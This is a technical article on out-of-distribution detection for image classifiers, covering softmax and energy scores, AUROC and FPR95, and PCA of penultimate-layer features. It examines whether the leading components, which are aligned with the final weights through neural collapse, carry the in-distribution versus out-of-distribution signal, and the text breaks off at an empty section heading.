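# Principal components of penultimate-layer activations and the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data

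## Features, final weights and out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier learns from examples of a fixed list of classes, and its designers normally test it on in-distribution (ID) images, which are further images from the same source. In use, the classifier also receives out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which come from other sources or show things that are not on its list. It still sorts these into its known classes, often with high confidence.

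Many detectors identify out-of-distribution images, those unlike the training data, using the network's penultimate layer, the last layer before the class scores. For each image, that layer produces several hundred numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which such points vary most, and can help show where in-distribution and out-of-distribution images differ. Granz, Heurich and Landgraf applied PCA to these points in *WeiPer* (2024) and concluded that the informative directions are those of the classifier's final weights. Other detectors successfully use information outside the main directions of variation, so this conclusion needs testing.

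### Why a classifier always picks a known class

Most classifiers rely on the closed-set assumption that the classes in the training data are the only ones that exist. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on cats and dogs, for which nothing else exists. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should reject the picture, but without an added mechanism it will label the face as one of the foods it was trained on.

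The cause is the network's last step, the softmax function, which converts the class scores into probabilities over the known classes. These probabilities sum to one, so some known class always gets the highest probability, even when the image belongs to none of them. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) shows a picture of rocks that a network classified as a baseball. Adding an "other" class helps only with the kinds of unfamiliar image that the designers thought to include, and nobody can collect examples of every kind.

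A classifier can assign most of the probability to one class even when an image is unfamiliar, because softmax uses the exponential function, which turns small differences between scores into large differences between probabilities. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the top class was 91%.

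### From an image to ten class scores

The running example is ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family of networks. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

A photograph x enters the network as a grid of pixel values. Successive layers turn it into 512 feature maps, each a small grid recording how strongly a learned pattern is present at each position. The network then averages each map over its positions, and the resulting numbers form the feature vector z, of length K = 512. No entry of z is negative, because the step before the averaging sets all negative values to zero.

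A single linear layer does the rest. It holds a matrix W, the final weights, with one row for each of the C = 10 classes, and a vector b of ten constants. The class scores, or logits, are

f = Wz + b.

The logit of class i is w_i · z + b_i, where w_i is the i-th row of W and the dot stands for the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. It also equals the length of w_i times the length of z times the cosine of the angle between them. A class gets a high logit when z is long and points in roughly the same direction as that class's weight vector.

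The logits depend on z only through its inner products with the ten rows of W, so moving z at right angles to all ten rows changes no logit. These rows span at most ten of the 512 dimensions, so at least 502 dimensions have no influence on the classifier's prediction or on any detector that uses only the logits.

Softmax finally gives the probability of class i:

p_i = exp(f_i) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_C)).

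If one class has logit 8 and the other nine have logit 1, the softmax gives the top class a probability of 2,981 / 3,005, or about 99.2%.

### A score and a threshold

An OOD detector adds a score S(x) and a threshold λ to a trained classifier. The score should be higher for familiar inputs, and the detector accepts x as ID if S(x) > λ and flags it as OOD otherwise. Some authors, including Valdenegro-Toro, reverse the sign so that a high score means unfamiliar. Setting the threshold doesn't require OOD data, since a designer can choose it so that the detector accepts a given share of ID images. Such detectors are called post hoc, and they don't change the network's weights or its accuracy on familiar images.

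The simplest score is the one that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

MSP(x) = max_i p_i.

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability that the classifier assigns to its predicted class. Its weakness is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If we lower every logit in the example above by 4, so that the top class has 4 and the others have −3, the MSP is still 99.2%, even though the top logit has halved.

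Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level. With its temperature parameter at the usual value of 1, the energy of an input is

E(x) = −log(exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_C)),

and the detector uses −E(x), so that familiar inputs score high. In the example −E falls from 8.01 to 4.01. A simple identity links the two scores: log MSP(x) = E(x) + max_i f_i. On familiar images the largest logit tends to be high and the energy low, so in the MSP the two terms partly cancel. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 photograph and one image from SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street-view pictures. Their network gave the two images softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, hardly a difference at all, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

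### Measuring a detector

Papers on OOD detection often report two measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random ID input as more familiar than a random OOD input. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

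Suppose a detector gives ten ID images a score of 9, nine a score of 6 and one a score of 2, and gives four OOD images scores of 1, 3, 4 and 7. Pairing each ID image with each OOD image makes 80 pairs. The ID image scores higher in all 40 pairs where it has a 9, in 27 of the 36 where it has a 6, and in one of the four where it has a 2, so AUROC is 68/80, or 85%. A threshold just below 6 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images (95%) and one of the four OOD images, so FPR95 is 25%.

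AUROC measures only ranking, so MSP can work fairly well even when its probabilities are badly wrong. The digit classifier gave noise images 91% confidence, but MSP still separated them from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually received even higher confidence.

FPR95 and AUROC can also disagree. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and SVHN as the OOD data, Liu and colleagues found that replacing MSP with energy cut FPR95 from 48.49% to 35.59% but also lowered AUROC from 91.89% to 90.96%. Energy did better at the one threshold FPR95 uses and slightly worse over the whole range. FPR95, unlike AUROC, also depends on which group counts as positive. Some benchmarks treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images.

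### Near and far data

How hard detection is depends heavily on the OOD data. The benchmark that most recent work uses is OpenOOD, which runs many detectors on common networks and datasets. Its first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), divides OOD datasets into two groups. Near OOD data differ from the ID data only in their classes. Far OOD data differ visibly in style or domain as well. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, revised and enlarged the benchmark, and their main test sets are these:

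| ID data | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-100's hundred classes do not overlap with CIFAR-10's ten, but both sets come from the same larger collection of images, so they differ in little except subject matter. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, Textures of surface patterns and Places365 of scenes. For the CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues removed images of ID classes from the OOD sets, including 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. ImageNet-1K's thousand classes cover so many subjects that they could not group its OOD sets by subject matter, so they grouped them by how well existing detectors performed on them.

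The boundary between near and far OOD data is partly a convention. Valdenegro-Toro lists iNaturalist as near OOD for ImageNet, while Zhang and colleagues list it as far. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) measured distances between datasets with CLIP, a separate model trained on images and their captions, and placed SVHN in a middle group for the CIFAR classifiers. Far data is not always easier to detect than near data. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, MSP reaches an average AUROC of 88.03% on near data and 90.73% on far data, but on CIFAR-100 it reaches 80.27% on near data and 77.76% on far data.

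The CIFAR-10 results also somewhat weaken the case for the energy score. On the same ResNet-18 networks, its AUROC is 87.58% on near-OOD data and 91.21% on far-OOD data. Both figures differ from those for MSP by about half a point, roughly the change expected from retraining the network with a different random start.

### Principal component analysis

MSP and energy are both computed from the ten logits, while PCA uses all 512 features and does not use the class labels or W. In the running example, the input to PCA is a table with one row for each of the 50,000 training images and one column for each feature.

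The first step is to compute the mean feature vector μ and subtract it from every row. The second is to form the covariance matrix,

Σ = the average of (z − μ)(z − μ)ᵀ over the training images,

a 512-by-512 table with the variance of each feature on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. The third step is to find the eigenvectors of Σ, the directions v that the matrix stretches without turning: Σv = λv, where λ, the eigenvalue, is here a number belonging to v and has nothing to do with a detector's threshold. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show why these are the directions to look for. If v has length one, λ is exactly the variance of the data along v. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction of greatest variance, the next has the greatest variance among directions at right angles to the first, and so on through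 all 512. The last step is to project: the coordinate of an image along v is v · (z − μ).

Suppose two features have a covariance matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), so that each has variance 5 and they tend to rise and fall together. The eigenvalues solve (5 − λ)² − 4² = 0, which gives λ = 9 and λ = 1. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), so the direction in which both features rise together has variance 9. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so the direction in which one rises as the other falls has variance 1. The total variance is still 10, and the first direction accounts for 90% of it.

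If each eigenvector is divided by √2 to give it length one, an image with centred features (3, 1) has coordinates 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 and 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. Keeping only the first coordinate rebuilds the point as (2, 2) and leaves a remainder of (1, −1), called the residual. Some detectors use the residual's length, the reconstruction error, as a score.

Jolliffe and Cadima reserve the term "principal component" for the projected values, whereas *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) applies it to the directions. The second sense is more convenient for comparing components with the rows of W. In this sense, the leading components are the directions in which ID training features vary most, and the trailing components are those in which they vary least. PCA doesn't force the leading components to align with the class weights, but in practice training brings them into alignment through a late-stage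 pattern known as neural collapse.

In OOD work, researchers normally compute the mean and the principal components from ID training features alone. They then subtract that mean from the features of every test image, ID or OOD, and project the result onto those components, so that the two groups can be compared on the same axes. It is less obvious which components to use. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier keep enough leading components to preserve a chosen share of the variance and drop the rest, reasoning that some directions may carry mostly nuisance variation. Jolliffe and Cadima, writing about PCA in general, observe that the last few components can be the interesting ones for finding outliers.

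## Comparing the two kinds of data one component at a time

Looking at each component separately is one way to find out which ones matter. Each image has one coordinate along a component, so a histogram of these coordinates is enough to compare familiar images with unfamiliar ones.

### The procedure

The comparison needs three sets of images: the ID training set, a set of ID images held out from training, and an OOD set.

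1. Compute the mean μ and the principal components v_1, v_2, … from the features of the ID training images alone.
2. For every image in all three sets, compute the coordinate v_i · (z − μ) along each component, always with the same μ and the same v_i.
3. For each component, draw the density of the coordinates in each set. A density is a histogram scaled to a total area of one, so that sets of different sizes are comparable.
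4. Measure the gap between the held-out ID density and the OOD density.
5. Measure the gap between the training density and the held-out ID density. This is the noise floor, the difference that appears even when the images come from the same source.

The first two steps are usual practice, and the detector in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) follows them too. Subtracting the OOD set's own mean instead of μ would centre both sets on zero and remove any shift between their means.

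The held-out set is necessary because training fits the network to the training images, so their features tend to cluster more tightly than those of new images from the same source. Comparing OOD images with training images would mix this effect with the difference between ID and OOD data. If the gap between held-out ID and OOD images on some component is 0.06, and the gap between training and held-out images is 0.05, the component provides very little information about OOD data.

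Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, used the same approach to study how to detect when new data differs in distribution from the training data. They fitted PCA on training data, compared held-out data with changed data, and included runs on unchanged data to check for false alarms. They also found that a noise floor can be surprisingly high. The official training and test sets of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, differ significantly. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centred. This difference did not harm the classifier, but anyone comparing OOD images with only the training digits would have counted it as part of the OOD signal.

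### The figure for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The analysis behind the claim that the signal lies in the class directions appears in a short appendix to the paper by Granz and colleagues. They applied PCA to the training features of a CIFAR-10 classifier and projected three sets onto the first 20 components: the CIFAR-10 training images, the CIFAR-10 test images and, as OOD data, CIFAR-100. Their figure shows six of the 20 components: 1, 6, 10, 11, 16 and 20.

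They saw spikes in the densities of the first ten components, which they thought were probably the clusters of the ten classes. The densities of the next ten components had less structure and looked Gaussian, and the ID and OOD curves were more alike. They inferred that "most of the signal may lie in the C-dimensional subspace" of the first C components, where C is the number of classes. They also inferred that the informative directions in a trained classifier are probably those spanned by the rows of W, and they built their detector on directions near these rows.

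This is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. It consists of one figure for one pair of datasets, and CIFAR-100 is near OOD data for CIFAR-10, so the figure doesn't show whether the conclusion holds for far OOD data. Granz and colleagues gave no number for any component, so "more similar" is a judgement by eye. The analysis also covers only 20 of the network's 512 components, and small differences along hundreds of trailing components could still add up to a useful signal.

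The appendix reports no angles between the leading components and the rows of W, so the link between them is inferred rather than measured. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a PCA of training features in which many high-variance directions aligned closely with the softmax-invariant direction, along which a feature vector can move without changing the class probabilities. A component can therefore have a large variance and still contribute little to distinguishing the classes, which is a reason to measure the angles.

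The boundary at ten is also less clear in the plots than in the caption. The coordinates range from about −2 to 4 for the 1st and 6th components, but only from about 2.5 to 4 for the 10th and about 0.5 to 2 for the 11th. Judged by width, the 10th component belongs with the later ones. A boundary at nine would make sense, because ten class means can differ from their overall mean in at most nine independent directions.

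### Putting a number on the difference

AUROC can be computed for a single component as well as for a complete detector. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) did this with features of tissue images. It projected the features onto each component separately, used AUROC to measure how well the coordinates separated the hospitals that had submitted the images, and plotted each component's AUROC beside its share of the variance. The same plot with ID and OOD data as the two groups would supply the numbers missing from the CIFAR figure.

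However, AUROC can miss a clear difference between ID and OOD data. Suppose half the ID images have coordinate −3 on a component and the other half have +3, while all OOD images have coordinate 0. The AUROC of this coordinate is 0.5, the same as chance, even though the ID and OOD values don't overlap. This example simplifies a pattern researchers expect in practice. *NECO* (2023), which introduced a detector based on PCA, proves that the mean of the OOD features projects to zero on the leading ID components if that mean is at right angles to the class means.

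Suppose that on one component, half the ID images have a coordinate of +3, half have −3, and every OOD image has 0. If we use the coordinate as the score, the ID images at +3 score higher than every OOD image and those at −3 score lower. AUROC is therefore 50%, the same as for guessing, although the two groups do not overlap. If we use the absolute value instead, every ID image scores 3 and every OOD image scores 0, so AUROC is 100%.

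The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance doesn't require us to decide in advance which end of the axis is familiar. Let F(t) be the share of a group's coordinates that are at most t. The KS distance is the largest gap between the two groups' values of F at any t:

D = max over t of |F_ID(t) − F_OOD(t)|.

In the example, half the ID images and none of the OOD images lie at or below t = −1, a gap of 0.5. At t = 1, half the ID images and all of the OOD images do, again a gap of 0.5. No other t gives a larger gap, so D = 0.5. D is below its maximum of 1 because it measures the best separation a single cut-off can achieve, and separating the images fully on this component takes two, for instance at −1.5 and 1.5. On the absolute values, one cut-off is enough and D is 1.

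OOD data can also lie outside the ID clusters. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, simulated ID clusters at −1 and +1 and OOD clusters at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The common measures give these values for the two arrangements:

| Measure | ID at ±3, OOD at 0 | ID at ±1, OOD at ±3 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the means | 0 | 0 |
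| AUROC of the coordinate | 50% | 50% |
| AUROC of its absolute value | 100% | 0% |
| KS distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| OOD standard deviation divided by ID standard deviation | 0 | 2.9 |

An AUROC of 0% is as informative as one of 100%, since reversing the score turns one into the other. The KS distance can detect a difference whether the OOD data lie further in or further out, but it does not show which. The ratio of standard deviations indicates the direction, so it is sensible to report both.

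Unlike these measures, a statistical test shows only whether there is evidence of a difference between the two groups. Rabanser and colleagues ran a KS test on each component and applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 20 components and an overall rate of 5%, each test's p-value must be at most 0.25%. With 10,000 images in each group, a KS distance of about 0.026 meets that threshold. A difference that small may be real, but it is almost useless for deciding whether a single image is OOD.

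A large difference on one component doesn't guarantee a good detector either. In the simulation by Ren and colleagues, the first of 1,024 dimensions separated the groups perfectly and the others carried no signal. They scored each input by its Mahalanobis distance, which squares the coordinate along each component, divides it by that component's variance and adds up the results. Noise from the 1,023 uninformative terms obscured the informative one, and AUROC was only 83.13%. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) reports a similar result for a real network, the image model BEiTv2. One version separated ID from OOD data more strongly than another along many directions, yet its false positive rate was no better.

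### Errors in reading the plots

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If v is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, so is −v, and software may return either. Flipping the sign mirrors the plot and turns an AUROC of 30% into one of 70%. If retraining the network flips the sign in this way, averaging the two runs gives 50%, which wrongly suggests that there is no difference between the two kinds of data. Reporting the larger of the AUROC and 100% minus the AUROC for each run avoids this problem.

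Components with equal eigenvalues cause more trouble, because any rotation of them is equally valid. Suppose three equally large classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from the overall mean, and all OOD images lie at the mean. The variance is the same in every direction of the plane, so PCA may return any pair of perpendicular axes. Along an axis through a corner, the classes have coordinates 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which makes two spikes, and the absolute value separates ID from OOD images with an AUROC of 100%. Along the perpendicular axis, the coordinates are 0, 0.87 and −0.87, which makes three spikes. The spike at 0 coincides with the OOD data, so the AUROC drops to 83%.

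Eigenvalues computed from real data are rarely exactly equal, but when they are close, a slightly different sample of images can rotate the components considerably. This matters most for the leading components of a well-trained classifier, because the class means tend to spread out symmetrically, which makes the leading eigenvalues similar. The number of spikes on "component 4", or its AUROC, may then depend on which images were sampled. Treating such components as a group and measuring the length of the projection onto all of them is safer, because that length stays the same when the components rotate within the group. In the triangle example, this length is 1 for every ID image and 0 for every OOD image.

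Absolute values are meaningful only if the ID data are centred on zero. In the example with clusters at −3 and +3, suppose the mean has coordinate 10 and we forget to subtract it. The ID images then lie at 7 and 13 and the OOD images at 10, so the AUROC of the absolute value falls from 100% to 50%. The KS distance stays at 0.5, because moving both groups by the same amount doesn't affect it. The CIFAR figure seems to show uncentred coordinates, since its training data lie between 2.5 and 4 on the 10th component, while centred data would average zero on every component. The shapes in the figure are still comparable, but its zero points have no special meaning.

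Some researchers subtract the mean of an image's class instead of the overall mean, which produces different components. In the same example, every ID image then has coordinate 0, and the variance along this direction drops from 9 to 0, so a leading component becomes a trailing one. The OOD images, which used to lie in the middle, now lie on the outside, 3 away from the nearest class. "The first ten components" can therefore refer to different directions in different papers.

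Plotting every component separately can still fail to show a difference that exists only in combinations of components. Suppose a quarter of the ID images lie at each of the points (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Half the OOD images lie at (0, 0), and the rest are divided equally among the four corners (±2, ±1). The principal components are the two axes, with variances of 2 and 0.5. On the first axis, half of each group is at 0 and a quarter is at each of −2 and 2. On the second, half is at 0 and a quarter is at each of −1 and 1. The two groups therefore have identical densities in both plots, even though no OOD image lies at the same point as an ID image.

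A theorem by Cramér and Wold, cited by Granz and colleagues, shows that if two distributions differ, their projections onto at least one direction also differ. That direction may not be one of the principal components. In practice, though, testing components separately may detect nearly as many differences as testing them jointly. Rabanser and colleagues reduced MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 32 principal components and simulated many kinds of change, affecting 10%, 50% or 100% of the data. With samples of 1,000 test images, separate tests on each component detected 54% of the changes and a joint test on all 32 detected 55%. However, they applied PCA to the images, and penultimate-layer features may behave differently.

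The last error is to choose the components by looking at the OOD test set. Ren and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance from only the first d components and tried every possible d, with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. AUROC peaked at 79.72% for d = 76, compared with about 75% for all components. They ran this search to give a rival method its best case, so the peak is not an estimate of how the method would perform in practice. Someone setting up a detector before seeing the OOD data could not know to choose 76, and the best d might be different for another OOD set.

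The CIFAR figure poses a milder form of this risk. Granz and colleagues tuned their detector's settings on separate validation sets, but the figure uses CIFAR-100, which is also one of the detector's test sets. The figure guided only a general design choice, so any bias is probably small. A stricter procedure would select components using one OOD dataset and report results on others, or select them using ID data alone.

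### Component-by-component results on other data

The closest parallel to the CIFAR figure comes from Ren and colleagues, who swapped the two datasets, training a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 and using CIFAR-10 as near-OOD data. For each component, they divided the average squared coordinate by the variance, which gives that component's contribution to the Mahalanobis distance. OOD images had clearly larger values than ID images on the first 120 components and similar values on the rest. Ren and colleagues conjectured that the first 120 components represent features that differ between classes, while the rest represent features common to all images.

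This supports the view that near OOD data differ mainly along leading components, and the evidence here also covers the trailing ones. Ren and colleagues subtracted class means before computing the covariance, so this is not quite a replication. Their leading components are the directions in which images of the same class vary most, which need not be the directions that separate classes.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) found a different pattern with far data in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* They compared CIFAR-10 with the house numbers of SVHN, also after subtracting class means. For each component, they divided the standard deviation of the SVHN images by that of the ID images. A few components explained almost all the ID variance, but SVHN had the larger standard deviation even on components that explained very little of that variance. The results may differ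 from those of Ren and colleagues because the datasets are further apart, though the two studies also used different networks and different ID data.

Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, plotted the share of variance that each of the first 80 components explains. They concluded that ID data concentrate their variance in the leading components and that OOD data spread theirs more widely. Shares of variance can mislead because each group's shares add up to 100%. Suppose the ID data have variances of 9 and 1 along two components and the OOD data have variances of 1 and 1. The second component's share is 10% for the ID data and 50% for the OOD data, although both groups have the same variance along it. The ratio of the two groups' standard deviations along each component avoids this problem.

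The number of components that matter also depends on the network, so a cut-off that suits one CIFAR-10 classifier may not suit other networks. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* compared how many directions several large image models needed for good detection. Some came close to their best false positive rate with a few leading directions, while others needed most of the spectrum. One vision transformer did best with mainly the later, low-variance directions.

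## Why the leading components carry class structure

PCA does not use class labels, yet the leading components of a trained classifier's features mostly describe differences between classes. Training causes this by making those differences larger than the other variation in the features. The effect is strong for a CIFAR-10 classifier and weaker for networks with many classes.

### Variance between classes and within them

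Every centred feature vector is the sum of two parts. If an image belongs to class c, and μ_c is the mean feature vector of that class, then

z − μ = (μ_c − μ) + (z − μ_c).

The first part is the same for all images of the class, and the second is the image's own deviation from its class mean. The covariance matrix splits in the same way:

Σ = Σ_B + Σ_W.

The between-class covariance Σ_B is the average of (μ_c − μ)(μ_c − μ)ᵀ over the training images, and the within-class covariance Σ_W is the average of (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ. The cross terms vanish because the deviations within each class average to zero.

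Suppose one class has activations at (3, 1) and (3, −1) and another has activations at (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The class means are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so the variance along the first axis is 9, all between classes, and the variance along the second is 1, all within classes. PCA uses only the totals, 9 and 1, but its leading component is the axis that separates the classes.

Σ_B has variance in at most C − 1 directions. CIFAR-10 has equally many images in each class, so its ten centred class means add up to zero and span at most nine dimensions, which make up the class subspace. With unequal classes, the same argument works if each mean is weighted by the size of its class. Σ_W can have variance in all 512 directions. The first nine components therefore roughly match the class subspace only if the variance along its nine directions is clearly larger than the variance along any direction outside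 it.

### How training changes the two parts

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for an image of class y is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If gradient descent could move the image's feature vector directly, it would move it in the direction

w_y − (p_1 w_1 + … + p_C w_C),

towards the weight vector of the correct class and away from a weighted average of all the weight vectors. In practice gradient descent changes the earlier layers, which moves many feature vectors at once, but the loss pulls on each of them in this direction.

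The pull differs from class to class, so the class means move apart and the between-class variance grows. The pull is strong when p_y is low and almost vanishes when p_y is close to 1. Images with a lower p_y than the rest of their class therefore move the most, which reduces the spread within the class.

The loss keeps falling even after the network classifies every training image correctly. In the earlier example, with one logit of 8 and nine of 1, the loss is 0.0082. Widening the gap between the top logit and the others from 7 to 14 cuts the loss to 0.0000075, about a thousandth of that.

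This pull lies entirely within the weight span, so the loss does not directly encourage the network to keep variation outside it. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument for training sets whose images all come from one visual setting, such as tissue slides or satellite pictures. Properties that all classes share, such as sensor type, don't help distinguish them, so cross-entropy gives the network little incentive to represent these properties. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, discourages representing them. The argument applies less directly to CIFAR-10, where the setting can reveal the class, as a blue sky does for an airplane.

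### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied what happens when training continues after the network stops making errors on the training set. They trained 480 networks from three families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, and reported the most accurate network for each of the 21 combinations. In these networks they observed four related trends, which they called neural collapse.

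**Features gather at their class means.** The within-class covariance Σ_W shrinks towards zero relative to the between-class covariance Σ_B. Papyan and colleagues measured this with the trace of Σ_W Σ_B† divided by the number of classes C, where Σ_B† is the pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ_B only in the directions where it is not zero. The measure therefore compares the two kinds of variance inside the class subspace and excludes any spread outside it.

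The centred class means approach equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, an arrangement called a simplex equiangular tight frame. The angle θ between any two means follows because the centred means sum to zero. With C classes and means of length a, the squared length of the sum is Ca² + C(C − 1)a² cos θ, and setting this to zero gives cos θ = −1/(C − 1). Three classes form an equilateral triangle, with angles of 120 degrees between the means, and four form a regular tetrahedron. For ten classes the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96 degrees.

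Each row w_c of the final weights becomes proportional to the centred mean μ_c − μ of its class, with the same factor for every class.

The classifier increasingly picks the class whose mean is closest to z. Papyan and colleagues checked this on test images and found that disagreement between the classifier's predictions and the nearest class mean fell towards zero.

### The spectrum of a collapsed classifier

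These trends determine what PCA should find. We assume that the classes are equally large and that the centred class means have length a and the symmetric arrangement above. Then Σ_B = MMᵀ/C, where M is the matrix whose columns are these means, and Σ_B has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the smaller matrix MᵀM/C.

The entries of MᵀM are the inner products of the means: a² on the diagonal and −a²/(C − 1) everywhere else. Multiply this matrix by any vector t whose C entries add up to zero. The i-th entry of the result is

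a² t_i + a² t_i/(C − 1) = a² C/(C − 1) · t_i,

because the other entries of t add up to −t_i. Every such t is therefore an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, and there are C − 1 independent ones. The one remaining eigenvector has equal entries and eigenvalue zero. After division by C, the between-class covariance has C − 1 equal eigenvalues of

a²/(C − 1).

Real features also vary within classes. If this variation adds a variance of s² in every direction, the first C − 1 eigenvalues become a²/(C − 1) + s² and all the others are s².

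In the running example, C = 10 and K = 512. If a = 6 and s² = 0.03, each of the nine leading components has a variance of 36/9 + 0.03 = 4.03, and each of the other 503 has a variance of 0.03. A leading component has 134 times the variance of a trailing one, so the boundary between them is sharp. But the 503 small variances add up to about 15, so the nine leading components explain only 71% of the total variance. Papyan and colleagues' measure of collapse would be 0.007, close to complete collapse, although 30% of the total variance lies within classes.

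Kamoi and Kobayashi report a similar share for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where nine components explained about 70% of the variance. It is unclear from their paper whether they subtracted the class means before computing this figure.

The nine leading eigenvalues are equal, so PCA can identify the class subspace but not the direction of any one class, as in the earlier triangle example. The ten class directions can't be principal components because the subspace has only nine dimensions and the directions meet at 96 degrees, so they aren't perpendicular as principal components must be.

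Along the direction of a single class, with a = 6, that class has coordinate 6 and the other nine have coordinate −0.67, so a plot of the coordinates has two spikes. A principal component usually combines several class directions, so the ten classes can have up to ten different coordinates along it. This fits the several spikes that Granz and colleagues saw along the leading components of their CIFAR-10 classifier.

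### Nine components or ten

Kamoi and Kobayashi separate the first 9 components from the rest. They describe this choice as arbitrary, but 9 follows from the geometry of centred features. Granz and colleagues separate the first C = 10 components because they are interested in the span of the C rows of W.

Ten class means can span ten dimensions if the overall mean μ is not subtracted, because the direction of μ also counts. After centring, a tenth component may still have a large variance, for instance along a direction that does not affect the softmax, but it would not separate the class means any further.

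The rows of W also tend towards a nine-dimensional subspace. A gradient step on one image changes row w_j by an amount proportional to (1 − p_j)z if j is the correct class and to −p_j z otherwise. These changes sum to zero over the classes, so the loss never changes the sum of the rows, and weight decay gradually shrinks their initial sum. Once the ten rows sum to zero, they span at most nine dimensions, like the centred class means.

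### Why the final weights match the class subspace

PCA finds the class subspace from the features. This subspace comes to match the span of the classifier's last-layer weight vectors because a weight component outside it does not help classification.

Suppose the features have collapsed, so that every training image's feature vector equals its class mean. Any row of W is the sum of a part inside the class subspace and a part orthogonal to it. The orthogonal part is at right angles to all the centred class means, so it adds the same amount to that row's logit for every training image and cannot help separate the classes. It also makes the row longer, because the squared lengths of the two parts add.

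When a linear classifier can separate a fixed set of features, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss almost always tends towards the weights with the smallest total squared length that separate the classes by a given margin. Papyan and colleagues used this earlier result to prove that the outside part disappears. They also proved that, for symmetric class means, each remaining row is proportional to the centred mean of its class. The proof assumes the features have already collapsed, so it explains why the weights follow the class means but not why the means spread out.

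Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, measured the alignment for each image as the cosine between the centred feature vector z − μ and the weight vector of the predicted class. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as OOD data, the average cosine was consistently higher for ID images than for OOD images during training. The difference appeared early. By epoch 50, a detector that combined this alignment with the length of the feature vector reached an AUROC of 94.44%, compared with 91.27% for MSP.

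The square of the cosine is the share of a centred feature vector's squared length that lies along the weight vector, so a cosine of 0.9 would mean a share of 81%. The lower average for SVHN is harder to interpret, because an image's feature vector may have a small component along the weight vector or a large one at right angles to it. Liu and Qin's plot supports the link between features and weights, but it doesn't show which of these explains the lower average for OOD images.

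### Classifying with the leading or trailing components

If the class means differ only within nine dimensions, a linear classifier should need only nine components. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this with the final features of their CIFAR-10 network. They applied PCA without subtracting class means, and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on different sets of components:

| Components used | Classification accuracy |
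|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% |
| 1 to 9 | 94.1% |
| 10 to 512 | 20.5% |

Keeping only the first 9 of the 512 components gave the same accuracy, to one decimal place. This is the clearest evidence that the leading components of such a network carry its class structure. The trailing components alone do slightly better than guessing, which would give 10%, so they still contain a little class information.

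The test covers only classification, so it does not show where ID and OOD images differ. A direction that doesn't help distinguish cats from trucks can still help identify a house number as unfamiliar, and Kamoi and Kobayashi found the trailing components useful for OOD detection.

### Why OOD images tend to fall near zero

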